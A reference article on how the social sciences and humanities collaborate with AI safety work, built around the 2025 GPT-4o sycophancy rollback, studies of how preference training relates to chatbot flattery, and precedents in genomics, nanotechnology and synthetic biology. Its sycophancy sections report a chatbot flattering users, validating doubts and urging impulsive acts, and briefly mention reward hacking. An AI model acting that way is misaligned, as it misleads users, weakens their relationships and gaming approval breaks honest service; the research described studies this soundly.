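# Subordination-service and agonistic modes of interdisciplinarity in AI safety

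## Why AI safety draws on the social sciences and humanities

AI safety is research and practice aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, though researchers dispute its boundaries. Much of the work is technical, such as developing training methods, building tests and looking for faults in models. But the harms fall on people and institutions, which sociology, anthropology, psychology, history and philosophy have studied for far longer than computer science has. AI safety projects therefore draw on the social sciences and humanities for evidence about how people behave and for arguments about what AI systems ought to do.

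### AI safety, alignment and AI ethics

Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value. AI ethics, a neighbouring field, studies the fairness, accountability and transparency of AI systems and their effects on people.

The AI safety and AI ethics communities both took shape in the mid-2010s, as organisations began to deploy AI systems. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) traces the first concerns of AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that a machine far more capable than humans could threaten human existence. In 2016 a group of machine learning researchers set out an engineering agenda for such concerns in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.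 AI ethics grew out of older research on the social effects of algorithms and gained momentum when deployed systems caused harms that people could document. It also acquired its own conferences, such as FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society).

AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly write papers within their own communities. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of the ties joined authors from the same community, and that about 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the two. They sorted the papers by keyword, which is an imprecise method, and by the same keywords 51% of authors with at least two papers had touched on both subjects.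 The topics therefore overlap much more than the teams do. The two communities also disagree about which harms deserve attention first.

### A chatbot that learned to flatter

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, meaning that a model affirms what the user believes or wants to hear when the situation calls for something else.

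The fault arose in training. Developers start with a model that predicts text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and their relative weights shape the chatbot's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

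OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to release the update based on the users' response. It completed the rollout on 25 April and began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. OpenAI said in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

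*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a general account of how training a chatbot on people's approval can make it flatter them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first ask people to compare pairs of answers and fit a scoring model to their choices, then train the chatbot to earn high scores. Suppose that raters pick the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55 times in 100. The scoring model then gives agreeable answers slightly higher scores, and training the chatbot to earn those scores can make it much more agreeable than the raters' slight preference would suggest.

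User preferences may explain less of chatbots' flattery than many researchers had assumed. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues suspect that developers' choices of earlier training data matter more than users' tastes. The models were small, and none learned from live thumbs-up data as ChatGPT did. The result therefore doesn't refute OpenAI's explanation of its own update, but it weakens the general claim that chatbots flatter because users want them to.

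### What user approval leaves open

Engineers can count how often users give a chatbot's answers a thumbs-up, but finding out whether a high count means the chatbot did those users any good requires studies of people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), a team from computer science, psychology and human-computer interaction, compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. Those who got the flattering one came away about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted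 it more and were more willing to use it again.

The participants all lived in the United States, and the experiment recorded mainly what they said they would do. Even so, it showed an effect that approval ratings cannot reveal, because the ratings moved in the wrong direction. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found a similar split with different tasks. They gave one model several sets of instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing it to change its answers to factual questions, the version told to put accuracy first stayed accurate 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions. People who discussed policy or worked on emails with the accurate version rated it less respectful and less satisfying. The study detected no difference in quality between their emails and those of other participants.

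Even measuring a chatbot's flattery requires judgements that no engineering method supplies. Agreeing with a true statement is not flattery, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a study from the technology company Meta, counted only inappropriate agreement. This required sorting users' claims into seven classes, including valid, contested, value-based and unverifiable. The automated grader matched the majority label on 275 of 299 test items, but three of the study's authors supplied those labels, and another team might have drawn the line between comfort and flattery elsewhere.

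The same study shows that what people prefer depends on which people one asks, and how. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at invalid claims about morals and personal relations in existing collections of human ratings. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between models, visitors preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points. In a collection designed to capture diverse values, annotators in five countries preferred the less agreeable answer more often, by 2.3 points. A sociologist would expect such variation in any survey, but it is a serious complication for an engineer who treats preference data as a direct measure of what humans want.

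None of these findings settles what a chatbot should aim at instead. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) divides alignment into a technical part, how to reliably encode values or principles in a system, and a normative part, which ones to encode. Gabriel lists several candidate targets: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what people's choices suggest they want), ideal preferences, interests and values. These can easily conflict in practice. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may instruct the chatbot to confirm that the friend was wrong, intend to calm down, press thumbs-up for sympathy, and have an interest in keeping the friendship. The friend also has interests but is absent from the conversation. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises the general question of whether developers should consider only the user or other people as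 well.

Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis" that engineers can build a system able to take on any values and leave philosophers to choose the values later. The choice of training method may already narrow the choice of values. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise a number, which suits moral theories on which people should maximise some good, such as happiness. It suits theories of rights less well, since on those theories certain acts are wrong even when they would raise the total. Training a system to learn values from human behaviour does not solve the problem, because someone must still decide whose behaviour counts, and what people do is no proof of what they ought to do. Gabriel therefore sees "limits to what can be done by technologists alone".

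An engineer could fairly answer that philosophers have argued about values for centuries without agreeing, whereas a training run needs a target now, and preferences are at least available. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) accepts part of this argument. It says that people form preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences are useful evidence of those things but a poor final goal. Gabriel asks philosophers to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to discover the one true morality. That task involves political theory as well as ethics.

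Technical researchers run into the same gap. One interviewed by Bo and colleagues said that "the really hard part is actually defining what is a bad output", and that the interviewee's own research had assumed such a definition. In the accompanying survey of 93 safety and ethics researchers, those in every discipline saw more use for studies with human participants than their current practice reflected. Technical researchers nonetheless reported the least collaboration with other fields. Money is part of the reason. One interviewee said a computational paper cost under $1,000, while another had given up a study of people using AI that would have cost about $300,000.

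### Working across disciplines

A discipline is a specialised field of knowledge with its own methods, training and standards of evidence. The usual terms for work that crosses disciplines date from a 1970 conference co-sponsored by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and *Typologies of Interdisciplinarity* (Klein, 2017) traces their later history. Multidisciplinary work places disciplines side by side on a shared topic and leaves them unchanged. Interdisciplinary work makes them interact, in ways that range from exchanging ideas to merging concepts, methods and data. Transdisciplinary work aims to go beyond the disciplines, either through a framework that spans them or by solving problems jointly with people outside academia.

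A report on flattering chatbots with one chapter by engineers and another by psychologists would be multidisciplinary. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues are interdisciplinary because they combine a computational measure of models' answers with psychological measures of their effects on people. A project in which users, therapists and regulators helped decide what a good answer looks like would be transdisciplinary. Many scholars treat integration as the test of real interdisciplinarity, but Klein notes that fields that prioritize the critique of knowledge dispute that test.

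Science and technology studies (STS) examines how science and technology are made and how they and society shape each other, drawing on sociology, history, anthropology and philosophy. Bo and colleagues count it among the roots of both AI safety and AI ethics. A psychologist might ask what flattery does to users, while an STS scholar would be as interested in how OpenAI came to treat a button press as the sign of a good answer, and why it gave favourable numbers more weight than experienced testers' unease when it decided to launch.

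These interests lead to different accounts of what went wrong in April 2025. OpenAI's written guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so one possible account is that the goal was sound but the company lacked a test for it, which psychologists could help build. Much of OpenAI's remedy fits this account, with sycophancy tests before release and more weight given to testers' impressions. The company also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but a philosopher could object that it still had not examined whether satisfaction was the right target. Cheng and colleagues point to the business itself, in which developers have little reason to curb flattery because it brings users back. They suggest that regulators could require audits of models' behaviour before release.

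Sycophancy in AI models can be treated as a problem of missing tests, unexamined goals or commercial incentives, and each calls for different expertise and a different remedy. Problem framing means deciding what counts as the problem, what would count as a solution and what to leave out. When a technical project invites other fields in, it matters who does the framing. Psychologists who join a project to build a sycophancy test may do excellent work and never get to ask whether user satisfaction was the right goal.

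## The three modes: integration, service and contest

*Logics of interdisciplinarity* (2008), by the geographer Andrew Barry and the anthropologists Georgina Born and Gisa Weszkalnys, distinguishes three ways in which fields can work together. In the integrative-synthesis mode, researchers combine the knowledge of several fields on roughly equal terms. In the subordination-service mode (service mode), people in one field set the problem and people in other fields supply what that field lacks. A psychologist who builds a sycophancy test for engineers, to meet a goal the engineers have already chosen, works in this mode. In the agonistic-antagonistic mode (agonistic mode), the work grows out of disagreement with what existing disciplines assume or leave out.

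The service mode in particular has influenced critical accounts of how natural and social scientists collaborate, according to Vienni-Baptista, Fletcher and Lyall (2023), whose reader *Foundations of Interdisciplinary and Transdisciplinary Research* reprints part of the paper. The original study concerned fields other than AI, but Born and, separately, a group around the computer scientist Virginia Dignum later applied the agonistic mode to AI.

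### The 2008 study

Barry, Born and Weszkalnys spent eighteen months on ten case studies in three fields that each connect natural science or engineering with the social sciences or the arts. In environmental and climate research, they studied the Tyndall Centre at the University of East Anglia, the Earth Institute at Columbia University and the Öko-Institut in Germany. In the IT industry, they studied the use of ethnography (long, close observation of how people live and work) at three corporations and at a software research institute at the University of California, Irvine. Their cases in art-science, where artists and scientists collaborate, included a laboratory in Western Australia, a master's programme at Irvine, and the schemes through which the Wellcome Trust and Arts Council England funded individual projects.

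The study used interviews and observation, so its own method was ethnographic too. The fields selected for it join very distant disciplines, and it did not examine differences between the countries. It can therefore show that the three modes exist and what they look like in practice, but not how common each one is.

### Why integration is only one mode

Scholars and policymakers had mostly assumed that interdisciplinary work means synthesis, in which two or more "antecedent disciplines" contribute roughly symmetrically to an understanding that none could have reached alone. In a study that Barry and colleagues quote, Veronica Boix Mansilla and Howard Gardner of Harvard accordingly held that reviewers should judge such work by the criteria of its antecedent disciplines, added together.

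That rule fails for a field whose founders want to change the standards of its parent disciplines. Suppose some researchers think that psychologists and computer scientists both misunderstand what a conversation with a chatbot is. Reviewers who apply the combined criteria of both disciplines will mark the researchers' work down for departing from those criteria in the ways that make it worth doing.

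Synthesis can also narrow the questions people can ask. In climate research, it can take the form of a mathematical model in which social scientists supply "society" or "the economy" as a factor that affects the climate and responds to it. Barry and colleagues warn that increasingly general models can themselves close off questions. A historian who doubts that "the economy" is a single thing with a single value has nothing to enter into such a model.

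Disciplines also vary internally, so they can't simply be added together. Theoretical and experimental physicists work very differently, and physical and human geographers differ even more. An AI company that "brings in psychology" therefore brings in only some kinds of psychologist. A psychologist who runs attitude experiments may have more in common with the company's engineers than with a psychoanalyst.

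None of this counts against integration where researchers achieve it. Vienni-Baptista and colleagues also reprint part of a 2013 article by Philip Lowe, Jeremy Phillipson and Katy Wilkinson on the Rural Economy and Land Use programme, which paid for British ecologists and social scientists to work together. One project asked why organic farms cluster in certain places, and how the ecological, economic and cultural effects of organic farming depend on what surrounds a farm. Neither ecologists nor economists could have answered both questions alone. A researcher on the project said that without the social science the natural science "becomes rather meaningless". Researchers in the programme also found it difficult to design a project within one discipline and add social science afterwards. These are participants' opinions of their own projects, not a comparison of results, but they suggest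 that integration has to begin before anyone settles the research question, which is a demanding condition.

The three modes do not correspond to the older terms multidisciplinary, interdisciplinary and transdisciplinary, which Barry and colleagues (2008) found of little use for analysis. In their scheme, multidisciplinary work can be in the service mode but never the integrative mode, because it leaves the disciplines unchanged, and transdisciplinary work can be agonistic. Readers sometimes mix the two sets of terms. For example, *Theorizing Interdisciplinarity* (Nutting 2019), a response to a lecture by Born, contradicts the 2008 paper by describing the integrative mode as producing something like multidisciplinarity.

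### Service and its uses

The 2008 paper defines the service mode as a hierarchical division of labour, in which one or more disciplines stand in a relation of "subordination or service" to others. The service discipline makes up for something the "master" discipline lacks. Many accounts give social scientists this role, with engineers and natural scientists bringing them in to deal with "social factors" left out of the analysis, or to correct the public's poor understanding of science. Barry and colleagues quote a writer who described how social scientists are expected to adopt the "correct" scientific definition of an environmental problem and then devise solutions to fit it.

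Barry and colleagues think this arrangement may keep each discipline stable and clearly bounded, and may hold back changes in knowledge. But stability can also be useful. The philosopher Ian Hacking has argued for "collaborating disciplines that need not be interdisciplinary", each with a strong base of its own. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern values a discipline for its ability to account for how it arrives at its knowledge. A psychologist who remains separate from a chatbot's engineering team can still explain why a questionnaire measures dependence rather than enthusiasm, and can defend that explanation to other psychologists.

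Some projects need this kind of help. An ecologist in the land-use programme admitted that farmers had often failed to take up the findings of applied research, and hoped that understanding farmers' constraints better would lead to advice that fitted them. Other ecologists wanted something else from their partners. Lowe and colleagues report a survey of what ecologists most needed to address complex environmental problems more effectively. About 44% said they should deal better with the human side of their work, 35% that they should communicate their findings better, and 22% that they should produce better ecology. A social scientist will probably have a narrower role on a team that wants to communicate its findings better than on one that wants to deal better with the human side of its work.

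### Contest between adversaries

By the paper's definition, work in the agonistic mode begins with a deliberate argument against established disciplines, rather than a synthesis or a division of labour. Researchers criticise the limits of these disciplines on intellectual, ethical or political grounds, and some also question the standing of academic research as a whole. They want to contest or get beyond assumptions about how anyone can know a thing (epistemological) and what sort of thing it is (ontological). They may found a new field that is more than the sum of the old ones, and they often hope to change the old ones as well.

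Some ethnographers in the IT industry, for example, opposed narrowly technical accounts of what a device is and how people use it. They also opposed existing sociological approaches to technology, so they were not simply siding with social science against engineering.

Born (2010), in *For a Relational Musicology*, describes a dispute that shows how contesting a discipline differs from adding a topic to it. Scholars of popular music had argued that the methods musicologists developed for classical music stress harmony, melody and form, and neglect timbre and fine shifts of rhythm and pitch. The musicologist John Covach replied that popular music would interest musicologists to the extent that it bore on questions they already asked, and that it was too much to expect them to care about different issues in all the music they studied. Covach would have added popular music as a topic without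 changing the discipline's questions, which the critics wanted to change for all music. Born objects that Covach's reply rests on the discipline's inertia rather than on whether its analysis is adequate.

Barry and colleagues join "agonistic" and "antagonistic" with a hyphen, without distinguishing between them. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who treats antagonism as a basic part of politics in *On the Political* (2005). Mouffe, however, defines antagonism as a struggle between enemies and agonism as a struggle between adversaries who accept each other's right to take part. She wants democratic institutions to turn enemies into adversaries.

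The distinction between agonistic and antagonistic critics matters to anyone planning a collaboration. An agonistic critic of a chatbot company might repeatedly dispute user satisfaction as a goal while accepting that the engineers are competent and should have a say in the decision. An antagonistic critic might hold that the company shouldn't build the product at all. The antagonistic critic could be right, but would have little reason to join the team, and the team would have little reason to invite them.

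Open quarrelling is a poor sign of either the service or the agonistic mode. Born adds that the agonistic mode does not imply overt conflict between a new field and the disciplines it came from. Colleagues can rethink each other's basic assumptions while staying on friendly terms. A bitter argument may also be only about deadlines, among people who agree entirely on what the problem is.

### Modes and logics

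The title of the 2008 paper refers to three logics, which are distinct from the three modes. A mode is a way fields relate to each other, whereas a logic, as Born and Barry (2009) define it in *Art-Science*, is a rationale, motivation or justification for bringing them together. The two are easy to confuse, and even the editors' introduction to the 2023 reader calls the modes "logics".

Barry, Born and Weszkalnys found three logics across their fields:

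- Under the logic of accountability, people justify interdisciplinary work as a way to make research answer to society, for instance by bringing scientists into contact with the public.
- Under the logic of innovation, they justify it by its contribution to new products and economic growth. IT companies valued ethnographers because these could find desires that customers had not put into words and that market research missed.
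- Under the logic of ontology, they aim to change what researchers take their object of study to be, and how they stand in relation to it.

The logic of ontology is the hardest to grasp without an example. Some scholars of climate research argue that scientists unknowingly build political assumptions and cultural values into their models. Others say that environmental problems call into question the boundary between the natural and the social. Similarly, an engineer may treat a chatbot's flattery as a property of its answers, which a good enough test could detect in the text. A sociologist might treat it as a feature of the relation between a user, a company and a product, in which case no test of the text alone could find all of it.

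British art-science combined the service mode with the logics of accountability and innovation. In 1996 the Wellcome Trust, a large funder of medical research, began to pay for projects in which artists would attract people uninterested in science. One administrator said that some members of the public "run a thousand miles in the opposite direction" when told about science. Born and Barry observe that such schemes treated science as finished and needing only to be communicated. The reasons given for a fellowship scheme that Arts Council England helped start in 2003 included the knowledge economy, so the artists were also supposed to help the country innovate.

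The Arts, Computation and Engineering master's programme at Irvine combined the agonistic mode with the logic of ontology. It spanned three schools, and its seminars covered computer science alongside conceptual art, feminist theory and STS. Beatriz da Costa, who taught there, made *PigeonBlog*, in which pigeons carried pollution sensors that sent live readings to an online map. Nutting describes the project as conceptual art, home-made engineering and environmental activism at once, and says it also called into question how local institutions measured pollution.

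Barry and colleagues report a "privileged relation" between the agonistic mode and the logic of ontology in all three fields. Part of this link is true by definition, because their definition of the agonistic mode includes the wish to contest ontological assumptions. They had also collaborated with scientists, engineers and artists themselves, and they describe their account of the logic of ontology as partly a reflection on the rationale for their own work.

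A mode and a logic can also combine in less expected ways. In *Consuming Anthropology*, Lucy Suchman recalls how ethnographers at Xerox's research centre PARC made room for their work in the 1980s by arguing that watching what people do was worth more than the opinions and preferences that market researchers collected out of context. This business case fits the logic of innovation, yet Barry and colleagues cite Suchman's research from the same decade as a challenge to narrowly technical ideas about machines. Similarly, an AI company might pay for a study of flattery to satisfy a regulator or to improve its product, and we could not tell from either reason who would define flattery.

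### Four questions for classifying a project

Barry, Born and Weszkalnys offer the modes as ideal types, simplified models against which one can compare real cases, and they say that several modes may coexist in one field. Their definitions do not amount to a procedure for classifying a particular project. The following four questions are this reference's own and do not come from the 2008 paper:

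- Who frames the problem?
- Whose standards judge the result?
- Who can stop or redirect the work?
- Can each field be changed by the other?

Three imaginary projects on the flattering chatbot show how the modes differ. In the service project, a company's engineers want to catch flattery before release and ask psychologists for a test. In the integrative project, engineers and psychologists start without an agreed measure and work out together what a good answer to a user in distress would be and how to train the chatbot to give it. In the agonistic project, a philosopher and an STS scholar join the engineers on the understanding that they may dispute whether user approval should guide training at all.

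| | Service | Integration | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who frames the problem? | The engineers, before the psychologists arrive | Engineers and psychologists together | The framing is itself in dispute |
| Whose standards judge the result? | The engineers': the test must be cheap, fast and repeatable | Both: the measure must work in training and reflect real effects on people | The participants argue over the standards as well |
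| Who can stop or redirect the work? | The company's managers | Both groups, through joint leadership | The critics have enough power to make the engineers reconsider the goal |
| Can each field be changed by the other? | Hardly: the engineers gain a test and the psychologists a new application | Yes: each group revises its methods and concepts | Yes: the critics aim to change engineering practice and may have to revise their own theories |

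The answers for a single project may point to different modes. The unease of OpenAI's expert testers before the April 2025 update could have opened a discussion about what the company was measuring, but the company decided whether to launch. The testers' role was therefore one of service, judged by the question about stopping the work.

Whether a programme survives can depend on the standards used to judge it. Irvine gave its art-science programme steady funding, so it eventually had to evaluate the programme. According to Nutting, the university could not devise criteria by which the programme had institutional value, and closed it. This is a serious practical weakness of the agonistic mode, because researchers who reject the existing standards still need someone to judge their work favourably, and new standards take time to be accepted. The university's difficulty does not prove that the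 work was good. A project can fail by the old criteria because they no longer suit it or because it is poor, and funders need a way to tell which.

### Cases that strain the scheme

A project can move from one mode to another. Suppose a company hires psychologists to build a test for flattery, and they find, as Cheng and colleagues did, that people prefer the chatbot that leaves them less willing to repair a quarrel. The psychologists report that satisfaction is a bad training target. If the engineers keep the target, the project remains in the service mode, however critical the report. If the engineers reconsider what to train for, the project becomes agonistic, and if both groups then work out a new measure together, it becomes integrative. Barry and colleagues say that one can understand the agonistic mode only over time, as a continuing effort to replace earlier assumptions. It therefore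 makes more sense to classify each stage of a project than to give the whole project one label.

Engineers can also serve other disciplines. Barry and colleagues saw scientists provide equipment for projects that artists had conceived, and they report that IT companies sometimes put engineers at the service of ethnographers. In the land-use programme, political scientists who studied the regulation of biopesticides and livestock diseases relied on natural scientists to explain the technical problems and the options open to regulators. Engineers who build a tool for a sociologist to record how teenagers talk to chatbots are also in the service role. The service mode is therefore a relation in which no discipline has a fixed place. However, the reversal may not extend beyond the small scale of daily collaboration, where Barry and colleagues found it, because an ethnographer who directs engineers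 within a project may still depend on managers who can cancel it.

Many researchers choose a service role. A psychologist may think the harm urgent, agree with the engineers' goal and have no wish to redesign machine learning. This still counts as service under the four questions, which concern control rather than consent. Consent does affect how we should judge the arrangement, since a researcher who could have asked for a larger role but did not want one has no grievance. But it is sometimes hard to tell whether the choice was free. Garforth and Kerr (2011), in *Interdisciplinarity and the social sciences*, noted that interdisciplinarity had become a high priority for science policy and research funding. A sociologist whose grant depends on finding a technical partner may accept terms they would not otherwise want.

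Integration in name only is harder to spot. Two groups may share a grant, a steering committee and a list of authors, with neither formally subordinate, while the social scientists' findings enter the work only as numbers that fit a model the engineers had already designed. Asking when the problem was framed, and who took part, will usually reveal more than the organisation chart.

### Does "subordination" prejudge the matter?

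The term "subordination-service" sounds pejorative, and the 2008 paper does little to counter that impression. Barry and colleagues write that integration can lead to new forms of knowledge, that the service mode "does not necessarily afford even this", and that people in the agonistic mode aim at more radical shifts. They rank the modes, at least implicitly, by how much each might change knowledge. Yet a statistician on a clinical trial works in service of the doctors' question, and few people would call that a defect of the trial.

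Klein calls typologies "neither neutral nor static", because their makers choose what to include and which activities to group together. Klein quotes the historian Harvey Graff, who finds the endless classifications of interdisciplinary work unhelpful, and replies that people who dismiss the terms lose a way of tracking how ideas have changed.

There are older, milder terms than "subordination". Heinz Heckhausen, who contributed to the classification that came out of the 1970 conference, called the relation auxiliary when people in one discipline borrow from another without much change in their own practice, and supplementary when they come to depend on the borrowing permanently, as teachers came to depend on psychological testing. An engineering team that uses a psychologist's questionnaire once would be in an auxiliary relation to psychology, and one that runs it before every release would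 be in a supplementary relation. Both terms describe what a field borrows and for how long, but only "subordination" indicates who chose the problem. An outsider can check that claim by asking who wrote the brief and who could refuse it.

One can therefore describe a project as subordination-service without judging it to be worse. Whether subordination harms a project depends partly on the project's aim. Barry and colleagues were interested in changes to knowledge, but AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm. For that purpose, a routine test that stops a flattering model from reaching millions of people may be more useful than a new theory of conversation.

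The other labels also imply judgments, but favorable ones. "Integration" suggests an equality that may not exist, and "agonistic" can make opposition look like insight. A critic who spends a year disputing a sound training target is working in the agonistic mode, but is wasting the engineers' time.

The stronger argument against service is that it can leave mistakes in the framing uncorrected. If user satisfaction is the wrong target, a better test will help the company reach it more reliably. The psychologists who built the test may be among the first to notice the mistake, but under a strict division of labour nobody is responsible for asking them.

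## Precedents in genomics, nanotechnology and synthetic biology

Public funders have paid ethicists and social scientists to work alongside new sciences since 1990. The main programmes accompanied genomics (the study of an organism's complete DNA), nanotechnology (engineering at a scale of 1 to 100 billionths of a metre) and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things). Embedded ethics places ethicists or social scientists inside computing courses or technical teams. It borrows from these programmes, as Moerenhout, Hunter and Ballantyne note in *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* (2026). Some of the people who took these jobs later wrote conflicting accounts of how much influence they had.

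### The Human Genome Project's ELSI programme

In October 1988 James Watson, first head of the Human Genome Project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that part of its budget would fund research on the project's effects on society. This became the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) programme. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces its history. The NIH genome centre spent 3% of its budget on ELSI grants at first and 5% from 1991, and in 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum. ELSI funding grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $23 million in 2021.

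Geneticists mapped and sequenced the human genome, while scholars in other fields applied for grants to study the possible consequences. The NIH's 1990 call listed nine topics, among them insurance and employment, privacy, genetic counselling, reproductive decisions and the history of eugenics. Almost all concerned how people might use genetic information once they had it. *On the Importance of AI Research Beyond Disciplines* (Dignum, Casey et al., 2024) treats this division of labour as an example of the service mode.

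Critics say that the ELSI programme placed social research "downstream", where scholars study the results of decisions that scientists have already made. (Upstream work takes place before a project starts, and midstream work during it.) Some bioethicists worried early on that the grants would make them beholden to the Human Genome Project, or shift their attention from the project to its applications. The philosopher Philip Kitcher later made similar complaints, according to *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*. He thought that ELSI scholars had done too little to steer the research itself, and that a programme housed inside the project could not produce independent criticism.

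A dispute in 1996 tested that independence. A working group of experts in law, ethics, genetics and other fields had been steering the programme and drafting policy on matters such as privacy and insurance. Francis Collins, Watson's successor, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics, and the group's chair, the law professor Lori Andrews, resigned in protest. The sociologist Troy Duster, who took over as chair, called the split of 95% for sequencing and 5% for social consequences absurd and suggested equal shares. Collins answered that the group's autonomy had limits because it was not a free-standing commission.

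By 1997 the working group no longer existed, and the committees that followed it mostly reviewed grants and suggested priorities. Dolan and colleagues suggest that Collins may have wanted to get rid of a group with its own agenda, or that the external review he helped commission may simply have moved its policy work to other government bodies. In either case, the head of the scientific project could overrule the ethics group, which had no such power over the project.

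Watson's motives were partly defensive. "It kept us from being attacked," he said of the programme, as quoted in *Grand Challenges in Global Health*. But research funded for defensive reasons can still be useful. Dolan and colleagues credit ELSI scholars with contributing to a 1996 law under which a genetic test result alone did not count as a pre-existing condition for health insurance, and to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. A report that drew on ELSI findings was also part of the evidence when the Supreme Court ruled against Myriad Genetics' gene patents. Within genomics, ELSI scholars improved consent forms and helped shape the rules for sharing data. Dolan and colleagues write from inside the field, partly from a centre that the programme funds, and any law has many causes, but it would be hard to argue that the programme achieved nothing.

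These results also weaken the complaint about working downstream. A different sequencing method would not have stopped an insurer from turning away someone with a risky gene, but a law could. The complaint is stronger when the harm comes from the design, as when a chatbot learns to flatter users from its reward signal.

### An in-house social scientist at Cornell

US nanotechnology policy developed amid these criticisms of ELSI. A 2003 law required publicly funded nanotechnology programmes to "integrate" research on societal, ethical and environmental concerns with technical research as far as possible. The law did not specify how, and one way to comply was to hire a social scientist. Viseu (2015), in *Caring for nanotechnology*, describes three years in such a post at the Cornell NanoScale Facility, where about 30 staff helped visiting researchers use its clean room.

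Viseu, an STS scholar, wanted to study how the facility worked and develop new ways of working with its engineers, but the management had a different role in mind for her. At the interview, the director asked whether it was too early to study the implications of nanotechnology, then asked her to name them. At her first staff meeting, colleagues introduced her as the "ethics coordinator", though she was not an ethicist. She later spent three nights in the clean room learning to make nanoscale structures, which won her some respect. The director was delighted and planned to list the visits as outreach in the facility's annual review, treating Viseu as a member of the public whom the engineers had educated.

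Her suggestions had little effect. When the staff planned training videos to prevent accidents with the machines, she proposed asking users what they found difficult. After a silence, a colleague said there were "so many problems with that", and the manager offered to consult users who were "accommodating". That would have left out the people most likely to have trouble with the machines. Viseu's proposal was modest and practical, so its reception is hard to blame on social scientists being too theoretical.

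In another clash, the director objected to two readings that Viseu and a colleague had sent to 81 undergraduates. One of them argued that the social issues in nanotechnology should emerge from research instead of being listed beforehand. The director compared the readings to mathematics lessons that teach the language of mathematics instead of teaching that 2 plus 2 equals 4. Viseu thought he wanted a list that scientists could tick off and forget, but a scientist who hears only that nobody can list the issues in advance has little to act on.

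The facility's managers insisted on an online database of publications about nanotechnology's social and ethical issues. Viseu protested that other groups were already doing this better, but was overruled. The database's website was the main item in the facility's reports on her work to its funder, the National Science Foundation. The funder could measure the size of a database, but a slow study of laboratory life would have produced nothing it could count. When Viseu announced she was leaving, the managers asked her to stay another six months, so they were apparently content with her work in the role they had given her.

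In the terms of the 2008 paper by Barry, Born and Weszkalnys, this was a service role, although the law described it as integration. Viseu concludes that such posts are "designed to fail" if the aim is to open science to new questions. She recommends hiring teams instead of lone researchers, keeping their funding out of the host's control, letting them define their own work and having their peers evaluate it. She also credits ELSI, despite its faults, with having its own grant-making structure and funding important critical scholarship, and she doubts that the same is true of nanotechnology's funders. A social scientist embedded in a laboratory may therefore have less freedom to criticise than one who works outside it on a separate grant.

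### Synthetic biology and the search for something after ELSI

At SynBERC, a US synthetic biology research centre funded by the National Science Foundation, the anthropologist Paul Rabinow and his colleague Gaymon Bennett hoped to invent a form of ethical practice in which natural and social scientists would collaborate as equals. According to Viseu's summary of their 2012 book, they met resistance and indifference. They were the only participants who depended entirely on the centre's money, and both the scientists and the funder expected the familiar ELSI kind of ethics. The experiment ended with Rabinow's dismissal. The two wrote that they "should have known better" and advised others to stay adjacent to the projects they study.

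Viseu was a young researcher without a permanent post, which she says worsened her position. Rabinow was an eminent professor and still lost his place, so low rank cannot be the whole explanation. But the summary gives only Rabinow and Bennett's side, and the centre's managers may have had reasons it omits.

Rabinow and Bennett would have preferred open disagreement to indifference, because they believe disagreement advances knowledge. Viseu replies that disagreement is productive only between equals. At Cornell, the director's objection to the readings ended the conversation, because he ran the facility and Viseu was on its payroll. This makes the agonistic mode difficult for anyone in a junior post.

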